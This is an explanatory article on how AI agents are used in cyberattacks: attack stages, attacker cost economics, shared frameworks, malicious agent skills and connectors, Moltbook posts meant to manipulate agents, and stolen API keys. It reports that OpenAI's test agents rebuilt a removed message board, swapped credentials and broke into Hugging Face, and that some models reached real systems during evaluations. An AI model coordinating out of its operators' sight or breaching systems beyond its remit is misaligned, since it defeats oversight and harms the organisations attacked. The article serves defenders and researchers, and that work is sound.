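# AI agents and the scaling of cyberattacks: shared tools, public evidence and defences

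## What is a cyberattack run by AI agents?

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to enter a computer system without permission, to steal or alter the information in it, or to stop it from working. Attackers include criminals who want money, intelligence services that want secrets, and people who have a political cause or enjoy the challenge. For decades, people did nearly all of the work themselves, using programs that each performed a fixed task on command. In a cyberattack run by AI agents, which some attackers now use, the agents carry out some of the steps that a person would otherwise have to take. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and reading the results. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write prose and computer code.

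The number of steps AI agents carry out and the amount of human supervision vary a great deal from case to case, and published accounts are often vague about both. Describing these differences requires some terms, most of which are older than AI.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what the intruder does there. The attacker first finds a target by learning which systems an organisation runs and where they may be weak, and then gets in. The first account or machine entered may have little value in itself, so the attacker widens that access until it reaches the systems that matter. Finally, the attacker takes data, changes records for gain or causes damage. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), splits getting in into two stages and counts the widening of access as part of the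 last stage. Any stage can fail, and stages can repeat because an intruder who reaches a new part of a network has to look around again.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker could use to get in. It could be a programmer's mistake or a factory password that nobody changed. NCSC uses the word more broadly to include users' errors, such as choosing a password that is easy to guess. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability.

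A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. It protects only those who install it, and publishing it reveals the flaw to everyone, including potential attackers. Owners of the software then have to install the patch before someone uses the flaw against them. In its assessment of the years to 2027, NCSC expects that AI tools will almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, and so increase the number of attacks on systems that have not been updated.

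A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before its vendor has a fix. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to prepare. The NCSC wrote in 2016 that zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds and were mostly used by better-funded attackers. It added that once a flaw became public, others soon turned it into a reusable attack, in some cases within days. Attackers of all abilities tended to try cheap, openly available tools first, and these worked because so many organisations neglected basic security.

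AI has already changed how quickly people find and repair vulnerabilities. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported remarks by NCSC's head, Richard Horne, that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. The main US database of vulnerabilities had listed nearly 8,000 across all software in the whole year before NCSC's 2016 paper. The two figures do not count quite the same thing, but the difference in scale is clear. At the time of Horne's remarks, in early November 2026, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Breaking into a network takes much more than finding a flaw, and defenders find many of the flaws themselves.

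Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and they use much the same tools as criminals. NCSC's 2016 paper already listed penetration-testing software among attackers' ordinary tools. The owner's permission separates a test from a crime, and nobody can build that permission into the software. The same problem applies to agentic offensive frameworks, which are software that lets AI agents automate stages of an attack or of an authorised security test.

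### How an AI agent works

It is easiest to see how an agent works in a harmless example. Suppose the secretary of an amateur choir asks an agent to find an evening next month when the church hall is free and at least twenty of the twenty-five singers can come. The agent plans to check the singers' replies and the hall's calendar. It opens the spreadsheet of replies and finds that twenty-three singers can come on the second Thursday, but the hall's booking page shows that a chess club has already booked that evening. The agent returns to the spreadsheet and picks the next-best date, a Tuesday when twenty-one singers can come. It checks the booking page again, finds that the hall is free and drafts a booking request.

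Nobody told the agent what to do about the chess club, but it used the result of one step to choose the next. An ordinary script that checked one fixed date would have stopped there. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes the same loop in attack software: the operator sets a goal, and the system breaks it into steps, runs tools, reads the results and chooses the next step. The system can also do this against many targets at once.

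In US government documents from late 2026, "super intelligence" (SI) can simply mean AI. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), refers to "super intelligence (SI) agents", and the FBI writes of "SI-driven" attacks. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but CISA had not seen one breaking into government networks. The wording changed because President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines "Super Intelligence" by pointing to the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law.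 That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which would include a spam filter. Some agencies still use both terms on the same web page.

### Three degrees of AI involvement

An AI system can take part in an attack by advising a person, carrying out steps under a person's direction, or running unattended. A simple way to tell these apart is to ask what would happen if the person left the keyboard.

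Where AI only advises, everything would stop at once. The attacker asks a chatbot to explain an error message or improve the English of a fraudulent email, then does the rest by hand. The choir's secretary would likewise get tips on comparing calendars but would still have to do the comparison by hand.

An agent under direction does the work itself but depends on a person for the important decisions, so without that person it would continue only until the next such decision. The espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 was of this kind. The category includes attacks in which the operator approves every step, as well as those in which the operator picks the targets in the morning and looks at the results in the evening.

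An unattended agent normally works toward a goal that somebody has given it, but no one approves or corrects its actions along the way. The person who sets the goal need not be an attacker. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, tests in which developers measure what a model can do. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) called the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed "autonomous hacks". Most of the models got in by basic means, such as exposed login details, so running unattended does not show that an agent is highly sophisticated. These cases also involved no threat actor in the usual sense of a person or group, criminal or state-backed, that carries out attacks.

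The phrase "AI-powered attack" can refer to any of the three. In an August 2026 opinion piece for TechRadar, *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner wrote that for years the phrase had mostly meant a human using AI to write better phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving something away) or to look for vulnerabilities faster. Werner thought that meaning was out of date because an agent had carried out an intrusion from start to finish that month. But attacks of the older kind still happen, so the phrase now covers both.

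Headlines can make these attacks sound more autonomous than they are. The Hacker News put "autonomous AI" in the headline of its story about the FBI's warning of 5 December 2026, but the story reported that human attackers still directed the tools, and that in the campaigns documented so far people had chosen the targets and overseen the runs. The headline of Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, is less misleading, but it still goes further than NCSC, which had spoken of attacks "assisted" by AI. Even careful official writing can mislead. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, opens by explaining that "agentic" means autonomous or independent. Taken literally, that would mean every attack involving an agent ran unattended. The briefing then quotes a more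 useful definition from IBM, which specifies only "limited supervision".

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public catalogue of cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of it. It groups them by how independently the AI worked. On 17 November 2026 it held 289 entries. AI had assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and run on its own in 25, fewer than one in ten. These labels only roughly match advice, direction and unattended operation. For example, the 197 include attempts to fool a company's staff by imitating their chief executive's voice, which involve no agent and hardly count as advice.

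The catalogue also grades the evidence that attackers used AI at all, rating 146 cases confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. A typical "strong" case rests on traces such as code that looks as if a language model wrote it. Such traces may be good evidence that a model was involved, but they are little help in working out whether a person ran the code by hand or an agent ran it unsupervised. This is partly why it remains hard to tell AI-assisted attacks from those run by agents. The company whose model the attacker used can often tell, because it may have records of the whole exchange, but the victim usually cannot.

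### Skill, labour, time and money

The degree of AI involvement describes how an attack was run. It leaves open how much easier the attack became, and that depends on what attacks demand in the first place. The barrier to attack has four parts:

- **Skill** is what the attacker has to know. Guessing a weak password takes almost none; finding a new vulnerability and writing an exploit for it takes specialist knowledge.
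- **Labour** is the number of hours that people have to put in.
- **Time** is how long the attack takes by the calendar. The groundwork for an attack on one chosen organisation could take months, by NCSC's account in 2016.
- **Money** pays for tools, computing and other people's help.

Attackers can trade some of these against each other. A gang with money but no expertise can buy an exploit, and a large team can finish sooner than a small one. But a fall in one does not imply a fall in the rest. Suppose an attack on one organisation takes ten hours of work, and a gang of five wants to attack a hundred organisations. That is 1,000 hours, or five weeks if each member works forty hours a week. If agents do nine of every ten hours of work, on many targets in parallel, the gang's labour drops to 100 hours and, if the agents are quick, the campaign takes a few days. The gang could spend more or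 less money than before, depending on what the agents cost to run. And if an expert spends the one remaining hour looking at the results and deciding what to do next, the gang needs as much skill as before.

Most official statements from 2026 concern the labour, time and money that attacks require. CISA says the frameworks let attackers work faster and target more organisations, using the same techniques and vulnerabilities as before. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC likewise expects attackers to gain speed, scale and efficiency while their goals stay much the same. In November, as Martin reported, NCSC added that attackers' costs were falling, largely because the frameworks are widely available and can run on cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision. It also said the agents' tools offer nothing that a typical threat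 actor could not already get. That is reassuring about new techniques, but it does not address what happens when people who are not yet threat actors start using the same software.

The clearest official hint about skill is that AI helps people who already have it. Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in a blog post covered by The Record that AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" makes it more likely that vulnerabilities will be found and exploited at scale. The gain he describes is in time, with work that once took years taking much less. He was not comparing skilled people with beginners, so his comment does not show that beginners gain nothing. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they had before. Measuring uplift for beginners requires watching beginners attempt the same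 task with and without AI, so faster attacks by experienced crews are not evidence of it.

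## Why would shared tools make attacks cheaper and more common?

Most cybercriminals want money, so they attack where they expect the proceeds to exceed the cost. On average, an attack pays when

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is what the attacker gains from a success and *c* is the cost of one attempt. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research set out an equivalent condition in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014). Herley counted failed attempts in the average gain, and his costs included finding victims and turning access into money as well as breaking in.

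Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal could make $2,000 from a small firm's data and that 5% of attempts succeed. An attempt is worth $100 on average, so a criminal who pays a skilled person $1,000 to make it would lose an average of $900. If an agent can make the same attempt with $50 of computing, the criminal gains an average of $50 and can move on to the next small firm. Cutting the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $50 lowers the amount a target must be worth for an attack to break even from $20,000 to $1,000.

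The agent can be worse than the expert and still make money. In the example, the attack would be profitable at any success rate above 2.5%. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about models that "hallucinate" vulnerabilities that do not exist. If that ruins a tenth of the attempts, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value. As for the $50, *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of research, puts the cost of exploiting a known vulnerability with GPT-4, a model from 2023, at a few dollars a time, excluding the cost of the rest of the intrusion.

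Attacks can become more common because each attacker makes more attempts or because more people become attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies these two increases to get "volume uplift". If each attacker made three times as many attempts and the number of attackers doubled, there would be six times as many attacks. The paper's models predict more attacks overall, but fewer by the most capable espionage groups when they use the best AI available. The profit condition fits espionage poorly because a government may want a secret that nobody would buy.

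### How a published tool spreads an expert's skill

Building an attack tool takes scarce skill, but copying one costs almost nothing. If a tool costs *F* to build and attackers use it *n* times, the average cost of an attack is

*c* = *F*/*n* + *m*

where *m* is the cost of carrying out each attack. Say an expert puts $100,000 worth of work into a tool (another invented number). Spread over 100 attacks, that adds $1,000 to each. If the expert publishes the tool and people use it in 100,000 attacks, it adds $1, and anyone who downloads a free copy does not pay even that.

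With older tools, *m* stayed high because a person had to choose the right tool, understand its output and decide what to try next. Agents can do much of this, so publishing an agentic offensive framework can lower both parts of the cost, whereas sharing an ordinary tool mainly lowers the first.

Attackers were sharing tools long before AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the 1980s and early 1990s as a time when small numbers of skilled enthusiasts wrote their own tools. As more people came online, newcomers started with tools that others had written and that they barely understood. Many of these tools were hard to use, so a side business grew in helping buyers set them up and run them. Sellers then found they could earn more by bundling the tool and the help into a service. A customer could rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,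 without knowing how to build one. Groups began to specialise in single steps, such as gaining initial access to a network, and some of the work went to badly paid staff with almost no technical skill.

Some developers now also supply ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to "affiliates", who carry out the break-ins and hand over a share of the ransom. Penetration testers share tools too. Metasploit, which first appeared in 2003, packages exploits for known vulnerabilities, which lets testers and criminals use them even if they couldn't write them.

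Attackers sometimes get tools that experts never meant to share. The US National Security Agency had known for years of an exploit for Microsoft Windows called EternalBlue before a group of hackers leaked it. In 2017, other attackers used it to build WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself from machine to machine. Because of the leak, they did not need the skill to find such a flaw themselves. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

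### Who used to escape attention

In 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, many without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed each year. Herley offered an economic explanation in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). The cost of a mass attack hardly depends on the number of people attacked. Once a criminal has the equipment, sending ten million phishing emails costs little more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's work. A targeted attack requires effort for every victim, so attacking twice as many people costs about twice as much.

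A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people than a mass attacker, so they have to choose rich ones. Most people are not rich and never face a targeted attack. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of the family dog. An attacker who learned the dog's name might get into that account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

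Choosing targets is also difficult. In Herley's 2014 paper, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker therefore has to find a visible trait, such as an occupation or postcode, that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). If agents cut the cost of an attack to a twentieth, one success in 400 is enough, and the trait has to be only 25 times as common. Finding such a trait is much easier but still hard. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even after decades of work on the test.

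An attack run by agents still costs something for each victim, so by Herley's definition it remains a targeted attack, though a much cheaper one. Carlini and colleagues describe an old trade-off between breadth and depth, in which an attacker could try the same thing on millions of people or study one bank closely, but almost never both. They expect language models to weaken that trade-off. An agent could search each victim's files for whatever is most valuable, which was previously too expensive, according to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). Attackers could also turn to software with few users, which has been a poor investment for criminals because an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with ten million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper.

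*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a similar argument about organisations, made in 2026 by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. Roth argues that skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. A firm with odd home-made software and a few forgotten servers was fairly safe, because no expert would spend a week learning how it fitted together. Agents can spend that week, and computing is cheap. Roth concludes that being obscure or unusual no longer protects anyone, and wants organisations to expose much less to attackers.

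Roth's conclusion is a little too strong. Even a cheap attack has to earn more than it costs, so in the invented example a target worth less than $1,000 is still not worth attacking. But Roth is right about the direction, and many organisations have been relying on going unnoticed. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations" and describe their position as a form of "security by obscurity". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Spending little on security may have been a reasonable gamble while attackers were scarce. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, also warns in *Faster AI attacks call for greater resilience* (2026) that small and medium-sized firms may be relatively more vulnerable.

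### Steps that stay manual

The jump from $1,000 to $50 assumes that agents do nearly everything. Suppose instead that they make 80% of the work ten times faster and leave the other 20% to a person. A ten-hour job then takes two hours of manual work plus 48 minutes of agent work. The whole job is about 3.6 times faster:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Even if the agents took no time at all, the job would be only five times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

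If cost falls in line with time, the $1,000 attack now costs $280. That is still too much for the small firm in the example, which is worth $100 on average to the attacker, and it will remain too much as long as every attempt needs $200 of manual work. But the threshold falls from $20,000 to $5,600, so more firms become worth attacking.

The timing of the manual work also matters. If a person steps in only after a successful break-in, the attacker pays that $200 in one attempt out of twenty, or $10 per attempt on average. With $80 for the automated part, the average attempt costs $90 and is barely profitable. A step that a person must perform on every target therefore protects small firms much better than an equally laborious step after the break-in.

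For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. They used incident records and expert interviews to identify "bottlenecks", the stages that take attackers the most effort. They argue that the main danger from advanced AI is a steep fall in the effort these stages require. Making an already easy stage easier would change little.

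Some bottlenecks are already easing. Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence said that attackers used to spend days or weeks working out their next steps or looking for help, and that some now ask an AI system during the operation (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Joyce added that some of the work still required technical understanding.

### Money, arrest and competition

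For a criminal who wants money, breaking in is often easier than collecting it. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Herley therefore argued that the supply of mules, not passwords, limited bank fraud, and that this was why stolen bank logins sold for so little. An agent that steals ten times as many passwords does not increase the supply of mules.

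Ransomware avoids much of this because the victims send the money themselves. In 2014, Herley mentioned it only briefly, as "another possible strategy". In 2025, Carlini and colleagues described it as a popular choice, with high profits per victim and plenty of ready-made tools for collecting them. But a ransomware attack can earn little and still do enormous harm. WannaCry's victims paid only about $250,000, at most little more than a dollar per infected machine, while they and others lost more than 16,000 times that total.

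The risk of arrest is another cost. If each attack carries a one-in-10,000 chance of an arrest that the attacker would give $1 million to avoid, that adds $100 to *c*, twice the computing bill in the first example. Automation does not necessarily reduce this cost, and someone who attacks a thousand firms runs the risk a thousand times. Murphy and Stone predict, perhaps correctly, that AI will reduce the cost, because investigators often identify attackers from human habits such as reused code and working hours. Hughes and colleagues point out that commercial chatbots also give police a place to watch for criminals. Attackers can avoid this by running open-weight models on their own machines.

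Independent attackers also compete for the same victims, which reduces the return for each, as Herley noted in a 2013 talk. Mass attacks are especially easy to notice and copy. If everyone has the same free framework, *V* and *p* may fall along with *c*, as victims run out of money or improve their defences. This limits profits more than it limits attacks. Hughes and colleagues found that when returns fell, people who made money from junk websites used language models to produce even more sites.

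Their study is also the best evidence against the idea that cheaper tools must transform cybercrime. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and up to mid-2026 they found no sign that AI had seriously disrupted the "hacking" side of the business. Ready-made scripts were already plentiful, so a lack of technical skill seldom held people back. The "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out was harder. By 2026 some forum users had agents doing routine administrative work, but many others announced software they had finished with AI's help and then complained that they could not make money from it.

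One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said that criminals were building AI into toolkits and selling them as services. Hughes and colleagues looked for advertisements for such toolkits but found none that used language models in a meaningful way. Their evidence is much broader than one person's impression, but it comes from open forums, which reveal little about closed gangs or state-backed groups. Their data also end a few months before November 2026, when CISA reported that it had responded to numerous incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks.

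### Defenders can use the same tools

Researchers who publish agents for penetration testing mostly say that they want to prepare defenders, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Many also say that their prototypes were too weak for criminals to use. The paper considers this excuse less convincing now that the agents have improved. Preparing defenders is still a good reason to publish, because a firm that can test itself for $50 may find a flaw before a criminal does, and a software company that fixes a flaw protects every customer who installs the patch.

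Defenders have their own bottleneck, though, because finding flaws is only part of their work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the cost of producing and checking reports by the number of reports that turn out to be genuine. Suppose a model reports 1,000 possible flaws for $1 each, a person needs an hour at $100 to check each one, and a tenth are real (these numbers are invented too). Each real flaw then costs $1,010 to find. If the model were free, it would still cost $1,000, and someone would still have to write, test and release the fix. Defenders with enough staff and good automation can handle this work very well. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. But volunteers who maintain free software in their spare time cannot hire more reviewers when more reports arrive.

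Fixing software flaws also closes only some of the ways attackers get in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, stolen or abused login details in 22% and phishing in 16%. Cheaper vulnerabilities therefore do not make every attack cheaper.

NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* states that defenders can gain a lot from AI but cannot use it in the same way as attackers. One reason is that defenders can tolerate fewer mistakes. An attacker can use an agent that fails nine times out of ten because there is always another target to try, but a hospital cannot use an agent that shuts down the wrong system one time in ten. Bureaucracy is another reason. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, contrasts attackers, who need nobody's approval, with organisations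 that must wait for budgets and committees and still run machines too old to update. Ellis exaggerates for effect, but the problem is familiar to people who have tried to replace an old computer system at work.

The balance may therefore depend on how much a defender spends. Murphy and Stone discuss a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that further investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, because the defender has missed many flaws and the attacker needs only one. More investment tends to help the defender when both sides invest heavily, because the defender can eventually find nearly all the flaws. A large technology company could thus become safer, while a small firm that delays updates for months faces more attackers with better tools.

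## What can AI agents pass on to one another?

AI agents can pass on anything that fits in a file or a message, such as a password, a list of targets, a set of instructions or a note about what failed. Agents that work for the same attacker already do this. Unrelated attackers download some of the same tools and instructions, and some use stolen or resold access to the same AI models. There is no public evidence that the agents of unrelated attackers share what they find with each other.

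### How much time sharing could save

Suppose 20 groups of attackers are all looking for a way to do the same thing, and each would need 100 days on average to find it alone. Suppose also that a group's chance of success on any given day stays the same however long it has been looking (mathematicians call this an exponential waiting time). With 20 groups looking, the first success comes after an average of

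100 / 20 = 5 days

If the first group to succeed shares what it found, all 20 groups have it at that point. If nobody shares, about half the groups are still looking after 69 days, and the last one takes about 360 days on average.

Real groups would probably gain less from sharing. Groups that use the same models and tools tend to get stuck in the same places. If the 20 groups are only as varied as four independent ones, the first success takes 25 days. Assuming a constant daily chance of success also overstates the gain, because it allows a group to succeed on the first day. If every group needs 30 days of groundwork before a search that takes another 70 days on average, the first success comes after 33.5 days (30 + 70/20). Even then, sharing saves the average group more than two months.

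Attackers also have good reason to keep a valuable zero-day to themselves or sell it to only one buyer, because each group that uses it may reveal it to defenders. If a single group would reveal the flaw after 100 days on average, the first of 20 groups using it would reveal it after five days on average. Advice on using ordinary tools loses much less of its value when others learn it, so attackers are more likely to share it.

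Defenders benefit from the same arithmetic. If 20 firms face a new kind of attack and each would take an average of 100 days to notice it, the first firm will notice after an average of five days and can warn the rest. Acting on the warning can take the other 19 much longer than reading it.

### Agents with the same operator

Agents in one system have to share information, because one agent splits up the job, gives the parts to others and collects the results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese-speaking operators who targeted roughly fifty organisations using a lead agent that handed out work to many others at once. A shared record kept target lists, stolen login details and standing instructions from one session to the next, so the agents could resume in the middle of a campaign. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks,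 Google Says* (2026) reports that Google had also seen attackers use teams of agents to speed up intrusions.

A shared record saves labour and time for the attacker who owns it, but it helps other attackers only if somebody leaks or steals it.

Agents can also start sharing information even when their operator wants them to work alone. The clearest case comes from OpenAI's own security tests. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its agents improvised a message board on its internal systems. They used the board to swap discoveries and login details, ask for help and divide up work, and they went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI removed the board without realising how important it was, and the agents made another.

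OpenAI concluded that by pooling their work, the agents may have become far more capable than any one of them alone. But some got in each other's way, and some neglected their own tasks to pursue things that might be useful to the group. OpenAI believes the habit came from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

The case shows that agents can build on each other's findings without a person arranging it. It is a poor guide to what rival criminals would do, because all these agents belonged to one company and had no money to lose by helping each other. Most also ran on the same model, and many were stuck on the same set of test problems.

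### Skills and connectors

Agents with different owners can share through the skills and connectors that people publish for them. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task requires it. A connector links the agent to an outside program or service. *SkillScreen* (2026) explains that a connector gives the agent an ability, while a skill describes how to use it. A connector would give the choir secretary's agent access to the church hall's calendar, and a skill might include an instruction to check with the chess club before asking for a Thursday.

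Skills are mostly ordinary prose, so an expert who cannot program can write one. Online markets offer many of them. The security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills for its report on the first half of 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

Attackers also write skills for their own operations, and Anthropic lists some of them. In one Russian espionage campaign, skills guided much of the work, and the person in charge stepped in mainly to revise them.

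Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) contains the best public example of a skill giving attackers other people's expertise. Google saw attackers experiment with a published skill that drew on more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases and was meant to help a model examine code as an experienced specialist would. Google did not link the skill to any successful attack, so how much it helped is unknown.

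*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) described attackers who gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of agent instructions. They were stealing login details on a large scale less than six hours after breaking into a cloud system. The report does not establish who wrote the instructions or whether anyone else could have used them. If they worked equally well for a stranger, publishing them would spread the whole method, but a file that works for its author may leave out things the author knows and never thought to write down.

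Using the same public tools can also make separate attackers look connected. The operations in Anthropic's report were unconnected, yet several used the same public attack frameworks or versions of them. Investigators who see the same method twice may therefore be looking at two separate groups that downloaded the same framework.

### Skills and connectors that harm their users

Installing a skill written by a stranger can be dangerous. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported malicious packages disguised as skills for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. These packages could steal data or install more malware. Google also warned that carelessly written skills could expose passwords even if their developers meant no harm.

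OpenClaw's skill market now scans everything people publish there, but scanning misses some malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a detector and tests it on seven markets. The detector flagged 620 skills. Two of the researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed that 400 were malicious, including 262 in three markets that already had security checks. The detector was wrong about more than a third of the skills it flagged, so a market that relied on it would still need people to review the results.

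ESET called more than 3,000 of its 900,000 skills directly malicious, about one in 300, and another 25,000 or so suspicious. These figures don't measure harm, which also depends on how many people install each skill. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August on attackers who copied existing skills and only later added code to steal login details. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims could be smaller, because a single user can download a skill many times and some downloads may have come before the harmful code was added.

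*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company AIR published a harmless fake skill as a test and said it reached 26,000 agents.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, covered another batch of malicious skills in November. In December, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) described fake connectors that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and began stealing before the user's agent had used them.

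Genuine connectors can also become dangerous if attackers compromise them. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to models from different AI companies. Most of the organisations at risk were exposed simply because they used popular software. Google found that the group stole login details from the projects' users and made money from them by working with ransomware and extortion gangs.

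### Platforms where agents exchange messages

Some websites let agents with different owners talk directly. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that collaboration between agents was a trend in the industry. His company's site has spaces where people can add their own agents to a joint project, and the agents coordinate through a shared message board.

The best-studied platform is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for agents that opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares it to Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other alongside their jobs. Many Moltbook agents also work elsewhere, as personal assistants or programmers. The site's front page at one point showed a count of more than 2.8 million agents. Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function*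 (2026) cites.

Moltbook is an obvious place to look for attackers' agents trading tips in public. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) analysed 228,684 posts from about the site's first two weeks. A language model sorted the posts, and a security specialist reviewed those it flagged as malicious. The study classed 3,378 posts (1.48%) as malicious. Most of its examples are attempts to cheat or take over other agents on the site, such as scams, requests for passwords and invitations to install untrustworthy skills. The example closest to shared attack knowledge is a post about how agents could act together as a botnet.

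The study's headline figure is much higher, at 18.28%, because it includes rude and manipulative posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites another study of Moltbook that found "action-inducing language" in 18.4% of posts. The two percentages measure different things and are close only by chance. For example, a post that urges other agents to back up their files is action-inducing but harmless.

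10a Labs did not measure whether any agent obeyed a malicious post. People could also post through agents' accounts, so it is unclear how many of the posts came from agents. 10a Labs linked 7,179 spam posts to two accounts that probably had the same operator, who published 4,999 of them in one minute.

Agents on Moltbook also shared warnings. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post from 30 January reporting that a scan of all 286 skills then on one market had found one that posed as a weather skill and stole passwords. Any agent that read and trusted the post could avoid that skill without repeating the scan. This is the defenders' version of the five-day calculation, although readers had only the post author's word that the scan had taken place.

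### Do unrelated attackers' agents share findings?

People arranged the exchanges between attackers that researchers have documented. TeamPCP made deals with extortion gangs, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found well-known cybercriminals planning a mass attack together, using a zero-day that Google believes they developed with AI. In neither case did one group's agents report to another's.

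Private exchanges would be hard to detect, especially if the agents used open-weight models running on the attackers' own machines, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that they never happen. It is stronger evidence against a large, open exchange, which would need to attract strangers and would probably attract security researchers too.

Setting up a way for criminals' agents to share information would be easy, given that OpenAI's agents improvised a message board without being asked, but establishing trust would be harder. A criminal who lets an agent act on strangers' messages risks following false leads or handing over stolen data, possibly to a police officer. OpenAI's agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on, which made them easy to manipulate. Criminals could limit the risk by sharing only with partners they already know, but sharing within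 a small group saves less time. In the earlier example, five groups that share only among themselves wait 20 days on average for the first success, compared with five days when all 20 groups share.

### Stolen and resold access to models

Attackers also pass around access to AI models. Programs usually connect to a commercial model with an API key, which works like a password and identifies the account to charge. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the activity appear to come from the owner. One French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political organisations and their suppliers, using only stolen keys to access AI models. In another case, criminals stole a victim's key and used it to attack others for about three weeks.

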